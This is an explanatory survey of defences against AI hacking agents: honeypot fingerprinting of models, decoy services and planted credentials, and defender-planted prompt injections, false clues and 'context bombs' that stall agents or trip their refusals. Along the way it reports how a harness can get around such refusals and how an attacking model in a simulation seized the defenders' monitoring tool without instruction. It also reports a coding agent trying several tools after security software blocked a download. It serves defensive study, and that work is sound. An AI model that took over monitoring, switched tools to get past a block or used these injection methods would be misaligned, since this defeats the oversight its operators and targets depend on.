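Trace, a method by Ediga and Chattopadhyay, identifies a model from the shell commands it types on a honeypot. It doesn't need the agent to declare a name or write prose, and attackers can't easily avoid issuing commands. According to Pasquini and colleagues, Trace identified the right model family in 98% of sessions. This isn't directly comparable with the 90% for their own method, Shibboleth, which distinguished 15 models, some closely related, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Trace distinguished seven families with one model each, in a single scenario, and used the same kind of sessions for training and testing. It doesn't identify the harness, and it works only if the attacker gets far enough to run commands. The SSH trap already records commands, so a defender could use both methods on the same visit.

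Ordinary websites can collect similar evidence. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro et al., 2026) used a browsing agent's actions on a page to identify which of 14 models was driving it, with an F1 score of up to 96% (F1 penalises both missed and mistaken identifications). But a classifier trained on one harness did not work on another until it was trained on both. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared seven browsing agents with people on a test website. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements separated the agents from people and from each other, while technical details of the browser were of limited use because several agents shared them. Both studies used harmless tasks, so they don't show how well the methods work on agents trying to avoid detection.

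### The tool and its operator

A defender who knows which model and harness an attacker used can look for the same combination in later attacks, and can test defences against the software attackers use. Lugoloobi and colleagues note that a website could also choose a prompt injection, or a way of exhausting the agent's budget, to suit the model.

None of this identifies the person or group behind the attack. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes several campaigns in late 2026 that all used Artex, an open-source security testing tool. Amazon attributed them, with moderate confidence, to separate groups linked to China, based on the language of the prompts, time zone settings, the choice of targets and the tools. Amazon could not have identified each group from its use of Artex alone.

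An agent can also imitate a known group. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the public profiles of five state-linked hacking groups and had it attack a simulated company network ten times. Between 55% and 80% of the techniques it used matched the profile it had received. In eight of the ten attacks, it took over the defenders' monitoring tool, which none of the profiles told it to do. This behaviour therefore persisted across the imitated groups. Such imitation makes public profiles weaker evidence of who is attacking, although the overlap does not prove that it would fool an experienced analyst.

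### Legitimate agents that look like attackers

A honeypot has no legitimate users, so misidentifying a visitor there does little harm. A real service also receives visits from customers' agents, whose behaviour increasingly resembles an attacker's. Among established AI agents tracked by the security company Cequence, the share of visits that involved signing in, buying or similar actions rose from 1.4% in May 2026 to 13% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets*.

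Trying a new method after a failure used to distinguish a human attacker from a simple script, but Sophos now sees harmless AI agents do it too. Its *When AI agents look like attackers* gives examples from customers' Windows computers. In one, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download the programming language Python from its official website using a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. When the security software blocked this, Codex tried several variations and then switched to another such tool. AWS's account of the visitor to its MCP server also treats changes of approach as part of an agent's behaviour.

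Names are equally unreliable on ordinary websites. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) describes an online marketplace that received 414,210 visits in one week under the name of a popular AI agent. All of them were failed sign-in attempts by attackers testing stolen passwords. At a telecoms company, a real agent presented itself as an ordinary browser while it signed in and reviewed customers' bills. The company recognised it by how quickly it adopted a new browser version. Customers took about two weeks to update, but almost all of the agent's traffic switched within 48 hours, as if one operator had updated every browser at once. The company judged the traffic harmless and let it continue under observation.

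Cequence recommends judging each visit by the visitor's actions and saving extra identity checks for risky steps, such as payments and account changes. A customer wrongly flagged as a bot then faces an extra check instead of being locked out. At one consumer brand, Cequence's behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days, about 82% of which had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. Cequence sells this kind of analysis, and the figure doesn't show how many legitimate logins the analysis also blocked.

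## Decoy services and planted credentials

An operator can avoid much of this uncertainty by adding things that no legitimate user needs. A decoy service imitates a real server but does no real work. A planted credential is a fake password or key left where an intruder is likely to find it. It raises an alarm when someone tries to use it.

### Why contact with a decoy is strong evidence

Suppose again that one visitor in 1,000 is an attacker. Half of the attackers try a planted key, while only one legitimate visitor in 100,000 tries it by mistake. An attacker is 0.5/0.00001 = 50,000 times as likely as a legitimate visitor to try the key. An attempt to use it therefore raises the odds that the visitor is an attacker from 1:999 to about 50:1, so about 98% of alarms would be correct. In the port-scanning example, four failed contacts multiplied the same starting odds by only 256.

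Contact alone is weaker evidence if the decoy is on the open internet, like Reworr and Volkov's honeypot, because scripts there try every address they can find. A decoy inside a company's network should receive almost no traffic, though a badly configured inventory tool might contact it. Using a planted credential is stronger evidence than contact alone, because the visitor has to find the credential and then decide to try it.

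Decoys can also make weak signs of an attack easier to notice. During an intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the attacker's early probes each looked too minor to escalate, according to SANS, a security training organisation. If one of those probes had reached a decoy, no ordinary traffic would have hidden it. SANS recommends planting fake identities, credentials and servers widely.

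Honeywords, an older version of the idea in Ghifiardi's *Optional Traps* (2026), are decoy passwords stored alongside the real ones in a password file. If the file lists 20 passwords for an account and only one is real, a thief who steals the file and can't tell them apart has a 95% chance of choosing a decoy and setting off the alarm.

### From an alert to a block

An alert doesn't stop an attacker until someone acts on it. Ghifiardi built a test system that acts automatically:

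1. An attacker tries to log in to a decoy, which runs the open-source honeypot OpenCanary. The decoy sends an alert.
2. A small program checks that the alert came from the decoy's address, removes the password the attacker typed, and signs the message with a secret key.
3. The gateway in front of the real service checks the signature. It rejects messages that are more than 30 seconds old or that it has already received.
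4. The gateway blocks the attacker's requests for 15 minutes, even if the attacker holds a valid key. Other clients keep their access.

Without the checks in steps 2 and 3, an attacker could lock out a legitimate customer by forging an alert or resending an old one.

Ghifiardi tested the system on Google Cloud and gave the attacker a valid key. The gateway refused the attacker's request for the records within 303 milliseconds of the start of the decoy login. An earlier version took 266 milliseconds, but both figures are single measurements on a system with almost no other traffic. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

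The block depends on how well the gateway identifies clients. The cloud test used network addresses, which several customers may share and an attacker may be able to change. An attacker can also run several agents at once and could continue with any that aren't blocked. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, the gateway blocked three of five attacking agents between 39 and 59 seconds after giving them a planted key, while the other two kept their access.

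### How decoys affect human attackers

The best evidence on human attackers comes from an experiment with over 130 red-teamers, professionals who attack networks to test their security. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes the experiment's design, which varied both whether the network contained decoys and whether participants were told that it might. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results for 123 of the participants.

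Each participant spent a day attacking a copy of the same simulated network, which had 50 real machines. For half the groups, the researchers added 50 decoys that answered scans like real machines but resisted every exploit. The warning was one sentence stating that there might be deception on the network.

| Group | People | EternalBlue attacks detected on real machines (average) | Successful exploits reported (average) |
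|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 3.87 | 8.4 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 3.82 | 4.8 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.90 | 2.3 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 0.87 | 1.9 |

EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit, worked on several of the real machines. Decoys reduced attackers' progress, and decoys combined with a warning about deception reduced it most. The warning alone had no statistically significant effect, although some participants who received it blamed their failures on nonexistent deception. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that a warning without decoys would work better on a real network, where old machines and odd settings give attackers more to be suspicious of.

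People who received the warning touched their first decoy sooner, after an average of 12 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for those who did not. The warned group seem to have gone looking for the deception, and one of them wrote afterwards that this had wasted a lot of time.

Every participant who faced decoys set off an alert before reporting a successful exploit of a real machine. Only one correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys. Of the commands that contained a machine's address, 52% contained a decoy's. Half of the machines were decoys, so random choice would produce about the same share. This suggests that the decoys probably worked by adding targets rather than by being especially tempting.

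These results may overstate the protection in practice. More than half of the participants said their usual jobs last a week or more, and nobody faced consequences for being caught. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also left out most comparisons that showed no significant difference, which makes the pattern look more consistent.

### AI models that recognise a trap and choose it anyway

*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security vendor Horizon3.ai, summarises *Honeyquest for LLMs*, a study by the company's researchers Prinos, Brush and Denton. They gave 21 models 174 questions about information that an attacker might collect, such as file listings and web traffic. The information included harmless details, real weaknesses and traps, and the models marked what they would attack and what looked like a trap. Each model answered every question three times, for a total of 10,962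 answers. The researchers compared these with answers from 47 people in an earlier study.

On average, the models chose to attack 78.5% of the traps, compared with 37% for the people. The four most susceptible models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, chose 92%. The least susceptible, Kimi K2 Thinking, chose 61%. Horizon3.ai claims that every model did worse than the best human attackers, but the white paper gives only the human average.

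When a model's written reasoning identified a trap, the model still attacked it 73.4% of the time and avoided it 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 expressed suspicion in 98% of cases and chose 73% of the traps, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised only 10% and chose 68%. Across all 21 models, recognition had almost no correlation with avoidance (0.08).

However, the models were answering a questionnaire, where they lost nothing by marking a suspicious line, while a real intruder who touches a decoy may lose access to the network. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, hrbrmstr (2026) points out that each model answered a fixed prompt in a single turn, without tools or memory. The models may also have been more willing than the people to mark anything that looked promising. They identified 77.6% of the real weaknesses, almost the same as their rate for traps, while the people identified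 44%.

This readiness may also explain why the traps did not distract the models. Deception made people 22% less likely to choose a real weakness but had no statistically significant effect on the models, which could mark both the trap and the weakness. Horizon3.ai therefore recommends using decoys to detect AI agents rather than relying on them to protect real targets. It also recommends conspicuous bait, because models chose obvious passwords and keys 83% to 100% of the time.

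### Agents in a live cloud account

Tracebit, which sells decoys, has tested agents that could take real actions. It has an unusually direct commercial interest in the results, since it calls AI agents that carry out attacks an existential threat to a company like itself.

In the first experiment, ten models tried to gain administrator rights in an Amazon cloud account. They took an average of 14 minutes, according to *Webinar* (Brucato, 2026), a summary of the 951 runs. In 95.9% of the runs in which an agent compromised the account, a decoy alerted the defender first. The median warning came eight minutes before the agent's first critical action, which is ample time for an automatic block like Ghifiardi's but little time for a person to read and investigate the alert.

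A second experiment used an account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. In some runs, Tracebit added one decoy entry to the password store, containing text meant to make the model refuse to continue. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) reports that in those runs, no agent completed an attack path without setting off the decoy's alert.

In the third experiment, *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), Tracebit added nine traps designed to waste an agent's time or turn it away from real targets. One led agents into cracking encrypted files, and another kept them waiting for a slow recovery service. Seven models each had two hours per run. Agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs without the traps, but in only 13 of 70 runs with all nine in place. Within the first five minutes, they had reached an objective in 41 of the runs without the traps and in none of the runs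 with them.

One of the most effective traps was a fake security report that labelled the real targets as decoys. With only this report added, four models reached an objective in 2 of 40 runs, down from 39 of 40. Some treated the warning as true and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited.

These figures measure the nine added traps, not decoys as a whole. The account already contained standard decoys in the ordinary runs, although one of Tracebit's graphics describes those runs as having no deception. Each model had only about ten runs per setup, and Tracebit excluded runs in which the model refused or its provider blocked it.

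Stronger models also resisted the traps better. With all nine traps in place, OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in eight of ten runs, while four other models never did. But the traps increased Astra's average running time from nine minutes to 81. Across the six models with complete cost records, spending per objective rose from $1.33 to $31.10. A determined attacker could easily afford that, so the delay is probably more useful to the defender, provided that someone responds to the alert.

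It is less clear whether defenders should announce their decoys. Brucato reports that warning a model can dramatically reduce full compromises, but gives no figure. As hrbrmstr notes, this conflicts with the Honeyquest results, in which models attacked traps they had recognised. The difference may arise because an agent in a live account has to spend time on each suspicious target, while a model answering a questionnaire can mark any number of them. The experiments also used different prompts and traps, which could explain the difference instead.

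### Decoys compared with fixing the flaw

Most of these tests compare a system with decoys to one without them. A defender also needs to know whether decoys add anything after the obvious flaws are fixed. Ghifiardi tested this with a mock record-storage service whose debugging page leaked the real access key. An agent running a small, four-billion-parameter Qwen model attacked three versions of the service 20 times each.

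| Debugging page | Sessions with stolen records | Sessions in which the gateway blocked the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Returns an error | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Supplies a planted key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The fall in thefts is very unlikely to be due to chance. Ghifiardi grouped the sessions into sets of three that shared a task and random seed. In all 20 sets, the agent stole records from the leaking version but not from the version with the planted key. If the two versions were equally safe, each difference would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 20 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)²⁰, or about one in 524,000.

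Fixing the leak therefore accounted for all the measured prevention. But the fix alone had already reduced theft to zero, so the test could not have shown decoys preventing any more. The test also ended after eight requests. A real attacker who found the debugging page closed would look for another flaw, but would first have to get around the block if they had tried the planted key. Measuring that benefit would require longer sessions on a service with a second flaw.

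The location of the bait also mattered, because a planted key is harder to ignore when it replaces what the attacker is looking for. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi left the real leak in place and put decoys elsewhere on the service. A model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored every decoy and stole the records in six requests. It did the same in a second session, but that session used the same random seed and the same number of tokens, so the two are effectively one observation.

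Both models were small, and in the main test the agent had the locations of the debugging page and the records from the start. A stronger agent might steal the records another way or examine the planted key more carefully. Even for this agent, zero thefts in 20 sessions is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%.

### Legitimate agents that take the bait

In another of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions. It opened the debugging page, used the planted key it found there instead, and lost its access. In two other trials with a legitimate agent run by a model, one agent saw the bait but did not use it, and the other ran out of time.

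Three trials are far too few to estimate how often this happens, but even a modest rate would make most alarms false. In the earlier example, one legitimate visitor in 100,000 used the planted key. If one in 100 did, an attacker would be only 50 times as likely as a legitimate visitor to use it, and the share of alarms that were correct would fall from 98% to about 5%.

Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of bait as strong but not conclusive evidence, and choosing a reversible response, such as the 15-minute block. The operator can also place bait where legitimate agents have little reason to look. Tracebit argues that a helpful agent usually reads the password it needs, while an attacker lists every password it can reach. That is plausible, but Ghifiardi's agent went looking even though it already had everything it needed. Following Horizon3.ai's advice to place conspicuous bait throughout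 a system would give such agents more chances to make the same mistake. A company could test its own agents against the decoys before turning on automatic blocking, and repeat the test when it changes models.

### Attackers who know the signs

Attackers can also learn to recognise decoys. Popular honeypot programs imitate real services imperfectly, and researchers have published many of the differences. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, tested how much this knowledge helps an AI agent. Their targets ran three open-source honeypots: Cowrie, which the earlier SSH experiment also used; Conpot, which imitates industrial controllers; and GasPot, which imitates fuel-tank gauges.

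Three open-weight models, with 27 to 32 billion parameters, each examined the targets with and without help. Both versions of the agent used the same probes, but the aided version also received an explanation of known honeypot signs and a rule for classifying a service from them. It correctly identified 97% of 1,008 honeypot services, compared with 19% for the unaided version. The signs appeared about equally often in both sets of results, so the unaided models had the evidence but usually failed to interpret it.

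The instructions nearly gave the models the answer, so this is better evidence that an attacker can automate known checks than that models are good at detecting deception in general. The test also gave them little opportunity to mistake real services for honeypots. The only real service was an SSH server, which the helped agent misidentified as a honeypot 0.7% of the time. There were no real industrial controllers or fuel gauges, so an agent that called every such service a honeypot would have scored perfectly on them.

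Models sometimes worked out the signs of a honeypot themselves by noticing behaviour that a real service would not show. Without help, Gemma 4 identified Cowrie every time but never recognised an industrial honeypot. Cordeiro and colleagues suggest that models do better with common internet services because the training data contains more about those services.

An agent that fails to recognise a decoy may also get stuck on it. PentestGPT, an existing attack tool that received no help, failed to interact properly with 626 of the 1,008 honeypot services. It either reached no conclusion or invented findings about a service it had never contacted.

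Operators could remove many of the known signs that reveal a honeypot by updating or reconfiguring it, but they often neglect to. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet-wide study that identified 7,605 honeypots by sending a single message to each. Operators had not updated 27% of these honeypots in the previous 31 months.

### Suspicion on a limited budget

An attacker can benefit from suspecting a decoy without being certain. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, studied an agent that had to divide a fixed budget among 20 servers, eight of which were honeypots. The agent ran OpenAI's o3-mini. It first discarded servers that looked very suspicious, then ranked the rest using this score:

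r = bV − (1 − b)P

Here b measures how genuine the server looks and V measures the severity of its known flaw, both from 0 to 1. P is the penalty for entering a honeypot, which the researchers set at 0.438. A server with a severe flaw (V = 0.9) that looks doubtful (b = 0.55) scores 0.495 − 0.197 = 0.30. Another with a less severe flaw (V = 0.7) that looks more genuine (b = 0.7) scores 0.49 − 0.131 = 0.36, so the agent tries it first. The agent lowers a server's score as it spends money there, and lowers it more sharply when it is using up its budget too fast.

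Xie and colleagues compared this method with choosing servers at random and with dividing the money equally. With $1 to spend, all three did equally well. With $5, the agent broke into an average of 3.66 genuine servers using this method, 3.00 using equal division and 2.33 using random choice. Each average comes from only three runs. Because o3-mini could break into at most four of the genuine servers, a stronger model might show a larger difference.

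The first check discarded four of the eight honeypots and no real servers. A second check, run after the agent had broken in, correctly separated all the remaining honeypots from the real servers and reduced the average amount wasted on each honeypot from $0.50 to $0.04. But this check relied on the lab's network rules, which restricted the honeypots more than the real servers. Many companies restrict their real servers too, so an agent using the check elsewhere could abandon real targets.

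A defender could exploit such caution by making real servers look suspicious. In the example, if the first server looked less genuine and its b fell below 0.5, the agent would discard it despite the severe flaw. Tracebit's fake report similarly persuaded agents that real targets were decoys. Xie and colleagues did not test servers disguised this way, and attackers who learned of the trick could give less weight to their suspicions.

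### Decoys made for one site

Defenders usually respond to published signs of a decoy by building fresh decoys for each site. A planted key can follow the company's own naming style, and a decoy server can run the same software as its neighbours. An attacker's list of faults in Cowrie would not help against either. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) goes further by planning honeypots from source code, while Pasquini and colleagues describe AgentSnare, a system that adds fake files and services to suit what the agent has done so far.

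Some of the results above support this reply, but only indirectly. Ghifiardi's agent tried a newly made planted key in 19 of 20 sessions, but it was a small model given no advice on spotting decoys. Tracebit made the names and settings in its test account resemble a real company's, and its decoys caught much stronger models, but it did not report how generic decoys would have done in the same account. The honeypots that Pasquini and colleagues built to identify an attacker's model were also new, and agents rarely suspected them.

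An attacker can still recognise a fresh decoy. Tracebit warns that AI can search large amounts of information about an environment and notice a decoy that doesn't match it, or one that nobody has opened for six months. The unaided models in *Rouxii* recognised some honeypots from inconsistencies alone. Operators therefore have to maintain site-specific decoys and create believable signs of use, without making an intruder's visit hard to pick out from the simulated activity.

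None of these experiments compared standard and site-specific decoys against an attacker trained to look for both. A suitable test would give the same strong agent general advice on recognising deception, then send it into two copies of a company's network that differed only in their decoys. The networks would need many real but unusual services, so that treating everything odd as a trap would hurt the agent's results. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with new models, since Tracebit expects published work on decoys to enter the models' training data soon.

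## Hidden instructions and traps that disrupt an attacking agent

A defender can write text that changes what an attacking agent does next, whereas most decoys depend on the agent making a mistake. This is possible because the agent reads the target's reply to each step before choosing the next one, and the defender controls that reply. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), agents rely so heavily on the text they observe that a defender can redirect them without modifying the model.

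The planted text can be a prompt injection or a false clue. A prompt injection is an instruction meant to make the model follow the defender instead of the attacker. A false clue gives the model plausible but false information, such as a wrong version number, without telling it what to do. Models have become better at refusing instructions from untrusted sources, but they still have to act on the information they find about a target.

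### Mantis

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, presented Mantis, a tool for defenders who know neither which model is attacking nor which flaws their own server has. It works in four steps:

1. Mantis runs a fake service beside the real ones. This might be a file server that accepts anonymous logins, or a login page whose error message hints at a common database flaw. A hidden note in the service's greeting can also suggest that it is vulnerable.
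2. It waits until the agent breaks into the decoy. A visitor who does so is probably hostile, and the researchers found that agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress.
3. It adds an instruction to the next reply and hides it from people. Control codes tell a terminal not to display the text, and on a web page the text sits in a comment that browsers don't show. The agent reads the raw reply, including the hidden part.
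4. The instruction poses as the next step of the attack. This worked better than telling the model to ignore its previous instructions.

The defender chooses in advance where the instruction leads. One option is a tarpit, which is meant to keep the agent busy. Mantis sends the agent to a fake file system where every folder contains more folders with promising names. In the tests, no agent turned back once inside. Mantis can also make each folder listing thousands of names long, which raises the attacker's costs because model providers charge by the amount of text. Costs rose most for PentestGPT, which sends recent results back to the model at every step, and less for agents that summarise or cut off long output.

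The other option is a counterstrike, in which Mantis gets the agent to download and run a script that gives the defender control of the agent's computer. Directly asking the agent to open a connection to the defender was less reliable, because models often recognised the command as malicious.

In the main tests, three agents running GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet attacked three beginner-level capture-the-flag machines, practice targets on which the attacker has to find a hidden string. The agents found the string in 134 of 150 runs without Mantis and in fewer than 3% of runs with it. In about 95% of the runs with Mantis, it protected the string and either kept the agent in the tarpit until its 30 rounds ran out or took control of the agent's machine.

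Most of Mantis's failures occurred when an agent made a mistake while attacking the fake login page and moved on to a real service. On two harder machines, Mantis misdirected the agent every time. But the agent had also failed every time without Mantis, so those runs don't show that the defence prevented anything.

### False clues throughout a system

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, plant their text in advance, in logs, file names, web pages and service greetings. They describe six tactics and 15 techniques, of which only one requires prompt injection and 11 rely on misinformation. The title refers to the three strategies behind them:

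- Cloaking hides a weakness. For example, a log entry claims that an update has fixed every known flaw, so the agent stops testing for them.
- Honey exposes the agent. The defender can put special characters in a planted password that a person and a model copy differently. The version that turns up in a login attempt shows which of them found it.
- Trapping stops or delays the agent. In one example, three files each claim that the password is in the next, and the last points back to the first. PentestGPT, running GPT-4o, kept going round to double-check. It began inventing hidden files after three rounds and hidden passwords after eight.

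The researchers wrote 249 such messages and placed them in 17 kinds of text that an attacker commonly reads. On average, a message had its intended effect 55% to 68% of the time, depending on the model. For misinformation, however, they counted a message as successful whenever the agent recorded the false claim in its notes, whether or not the attack failed.

More direct evidence comes from a test in which PentestGPT attacked 11 capture-the-flag machines, three times each without protection and three times each with ten planted messages. It never broke into a protected machine, which the researchers report as a 100% success rate for the defense. But it broke into the unprotected machines in only 14 of 33 runs, and four of them it never broke into at all. The drop from 14 break-ins to none is still substantial.

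Ayzenshteyn and colleagues then gave the attacker several ways to recognise the planted messages. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Attacker's countermeasure | Planted messages that still worked | Harmless text wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | Not applicable |
| Relevant excerpts from the paper | 78% | 9% |
| Extra training on examples | 11% | 49% |
| Majority vote of several detectors | 14% | 25% |
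| Prompt describing the defences | 1% | 94% |

The last attacker avoided nearly every trap by distrusting nearly everything. The majority vote was more practical, but an agent exploring a protected system will meet more than one trap. If each trap works with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* traps works is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.142 and ten traps, the chance that at least one works is 78%. The formula assumes that the traps work independently, which favors the defender, because an agent that sees through one false log entry may well see through the other nine.

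An agent that wrongly rejects harmless text can also lose information it needs. If an attack depends on four genuine clues and the agent independently discards each with a probability of 25%, it keeps all four only 0.75⁴ ≈ 32% of the time. An attacker can run the agent again, but each run costs money and gives the defender another chance to notice the attack. These tests used models from 2024, and a stronger model might separate true clues from false ones more accurately.

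### Context bombs

In July 2026, Tracebit tested "context bombs", its name for short texts designed to trigger a model's safeguards. Each text mentions a subject that the model, or the company running it, refuses to handle. After the agent reads the text, the model may refuse all further work, including the attack.

An agent has usually read so much by the time it finds such a text that a short passage has little influence. To find texts that still worked, Tracebit built a fuzzer that hid candidates in a small simulated cloud account and gave an agent routine work there. Tracebit then planted the best ones in the larger test account described earlier, as the contents of a decoy password entry. Texts about dangerous biology worked best on the leading Western models, and Chinese-language texts about politically sensitive subjects on Chinese models run by Chinese providers. Adding a conventional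 prompt injection often strengthened the effect.

| Model | Measure | Without a context bomb | With one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gained administrator rights | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Completed any attack path | 90% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Gained administrator rights | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Completed any attack path | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Completed any attack path | 80% | 22% |

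Across all five models, the share of runs in which the agent gained administrator rights fell from 57% to 5%, according to Tracebit's summary. The experiment had 152 runs, or about 15 for each model in each condition, so a model with a result of 0% could still have a true rate of up to about 20%. The comparison runs had no decoy, so the test measured the combined effect of the decoy and its text, although one extra password entry alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

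An attacker has several ways around a context bomb. *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, points out that the method works only against agents with guardrails, and that attackers increasingly run their own models. Tracebit has not tested models with their safeguards removed. In one of its examples, DeepSeek's online service halted the run with a content warning, but an attacker who ran the same open-weight model on their own computers would avoid that filter. A harness could also respond to a refusal by deleting the last reply and continuing, or by switching to another model.

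The texts could also stop a company's own agents. Tracebit suggests choosing texts aimed at models the company doesn't use, and putting them where an agent with a specific job has no reason to look. The texts might also alarm employees who find them. Early tests suggest that they stay about 90% effective when written in a simple encoding that models readily decode but people usually won't.

### Current models and planted text

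Mantis's results are poor evidence about late-2026 models, because AI companies now train models to resist injected instructions. For example, the injection that Pasquini and colleagues tried in the Shibboleth study never worked. Even on the older models in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, adding an injection to a false clue generally made the clue less effective.

Models are still vulnerable to injection, though. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that repeatedly revised its injections based on the replies it received. It extracted every secret in the instructions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first two within ten rounds. A defender rarely gets many attempts at the same attacking agent, but could test injections on a popular model beforehand and use only those that worked, much as Tracebit did with its fuzzer.

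Context bombs, by contrast, only need the model to react to a forbidden subject, not to obey an instruction, so stricter safeguards could make them more effective. But AI companies have a good reason to remove this weakness, since anyone could use the same texts to shut down legitimate agents. The companies could train models to distinguish between a user who requests something dangerous and a file that merely mentions it.

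Deception without explicit instructions still works on recent models. Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, examined 12 open-source tools that use AI agents to attack systems. They built a target that made running its code look like a way to complete the task, with no explicit injection. The agents ran the code almost every time, even with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

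Traps that stop a cheap model may only delay a better one. When Tracebit combined its nine traps, which mostly relied on misleading evidence, Astra usually still reached an objective. Claude Opus did so in only three of ten runs and GLM in two, while Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Cyber never did.

### How a failed injection exposes the decoy

A real file server has no reason to contain text addressed to a visitor's language model, so an agent that notices such text has strong evidence of a trap. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, injections often failed because the model or its provider detected the manipulation, and the resulting refusals identified the trap. The failed injection in the Shibboleth study likewise led many agents to call the server a honeypot or a trap.

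A false clue reveals less to an agent that rejects it than a hidden instruction does, because real systems are full of outdated logs, wrong version numbers and passwords that no longer work. Ghifiardi left hidden instructions out of the decoys in the credential tests so that the defence would not depend on how a particular model handled them.

Suppose a plain decoy holds an agent for 20 minutes on average. With an injection added, agents that obey it stay for an hour, but the others recognise the trap and leave immediately. The injection increases the average delay only if more than a third of agents obey it, since 60 × 1/3 = 20. Recognition could reduce the delay further if the attacker runs many agents together, because one that recognises the trap can warn the rest.

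The defender can limit this loss by raising the alarm first. Tracebit's decoy sends an alert when an agent reads the entry, whether or not the text stops the agent. Mantis similarly sends an instruction only after a visitor has broken into the decoy. If the injection fails, the defender loses the chance to keep watching or delaying the agent but has already been alerted.

### Risks of striking back

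Mantis's counterstrike is a form of hacking back, in which the victim of an attack breaks into the attacker's computer. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, or to deliberately damage a computer by sending it code. In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer to try to gain access that one knows is unauthorised. Neither law has a general exception for victims of an attack. Members of the US Congress proposed a limited one in 2017 and 2019, but neither bill passed.

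A defender would probably have a weak case in arguing that the attacker's own agent chose to run the script. Much ordinary malware also relies on tricking someone into running it, and a deceived agent can hardly give permission on its owner's behalf. The UK wording seems to fit the case closely, since the defender's script causes the computer to give the defender access. The computer may also be in another country with its own laws.

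Pasquini and colleagues acknowledged the legal and ethical problems and ran Mantis only in isolated tests. In the Shibboleth study, they wrote that such methods are not generally applicable because they can count as hacking back.

There are also practical objections to striking back. Attackers often work from computers they have already broken into, so a counterstrike could hit a hospital or a small business that is itself a victim. Mantis runs a test command to confirm that it controls the machine, but this doesn't show who owns it. Seizing the machine could interrupt its owner's work or destroy evidence that the police need. A careful attacker may also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a counterstrike would find nothing of value.

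Traps are also likely to harm authorised testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems. Many testers use the same AI tools as criminals. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini and colleagues show that a hostile target could get from the agent to its operator's own computer in ten of the 12 tools they studied. A tester's computer might hold confidential reports on other clients. Most of the tools also exposed the API keys to which model use is billed. The researchers used these findings to build BlackSea, a defensive system that plants booby-trapped files for attacking agents. BlackSea carries the same risk, because an authorised tester's agent will open those files too.

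### Traps that only waste time

A tarpit on the defender's own server avoids most of these problems. The defender doesn't enter anyone else's computer or need to know who owns it, and an authorised tester who gets caught loses time but keeps control of their machine. Tracebit quotes a talk about the Hugging Face intrusion in which OpenAI recommended deception and planted credentials to slow attacking agents down. OpenAI reasoned that an agent loses time when it can't tell whether a password will work or set off an alarm.

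Such traps can also be cheap to run. Tracebit's are fixed, so the defender pays no model fees when an agent enters one, while the attacker pays for every step. In one trap, agents had to crack a series of encrypted files. This raised GLM's average time to its first objective from four minutes to 31, but it still reached at least one objective in all ten runs. With all nine traps in place, the average cost of running Astra rose from $5.55 to $21.77, and the average number of objectives it completed per run fell from 2.4 to 1.1.

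GLM's extra 27 minutes help the defender only if somebody responds to the alert. Tracebit argues that steering agents away from real targets matters more than delaying them, because some attackers have plenty of time and money and can run many agents at once. An attacker can also limit the delay with ordinary changes to the harness, such as cutting off long replies or setting a time limit for each lead. If nine of ten leads are traps and the limit is five minutes, the traps can waste at most 45 minutes. But a strict limit may make the agent abandon a real flaw that takes longer to exploit.

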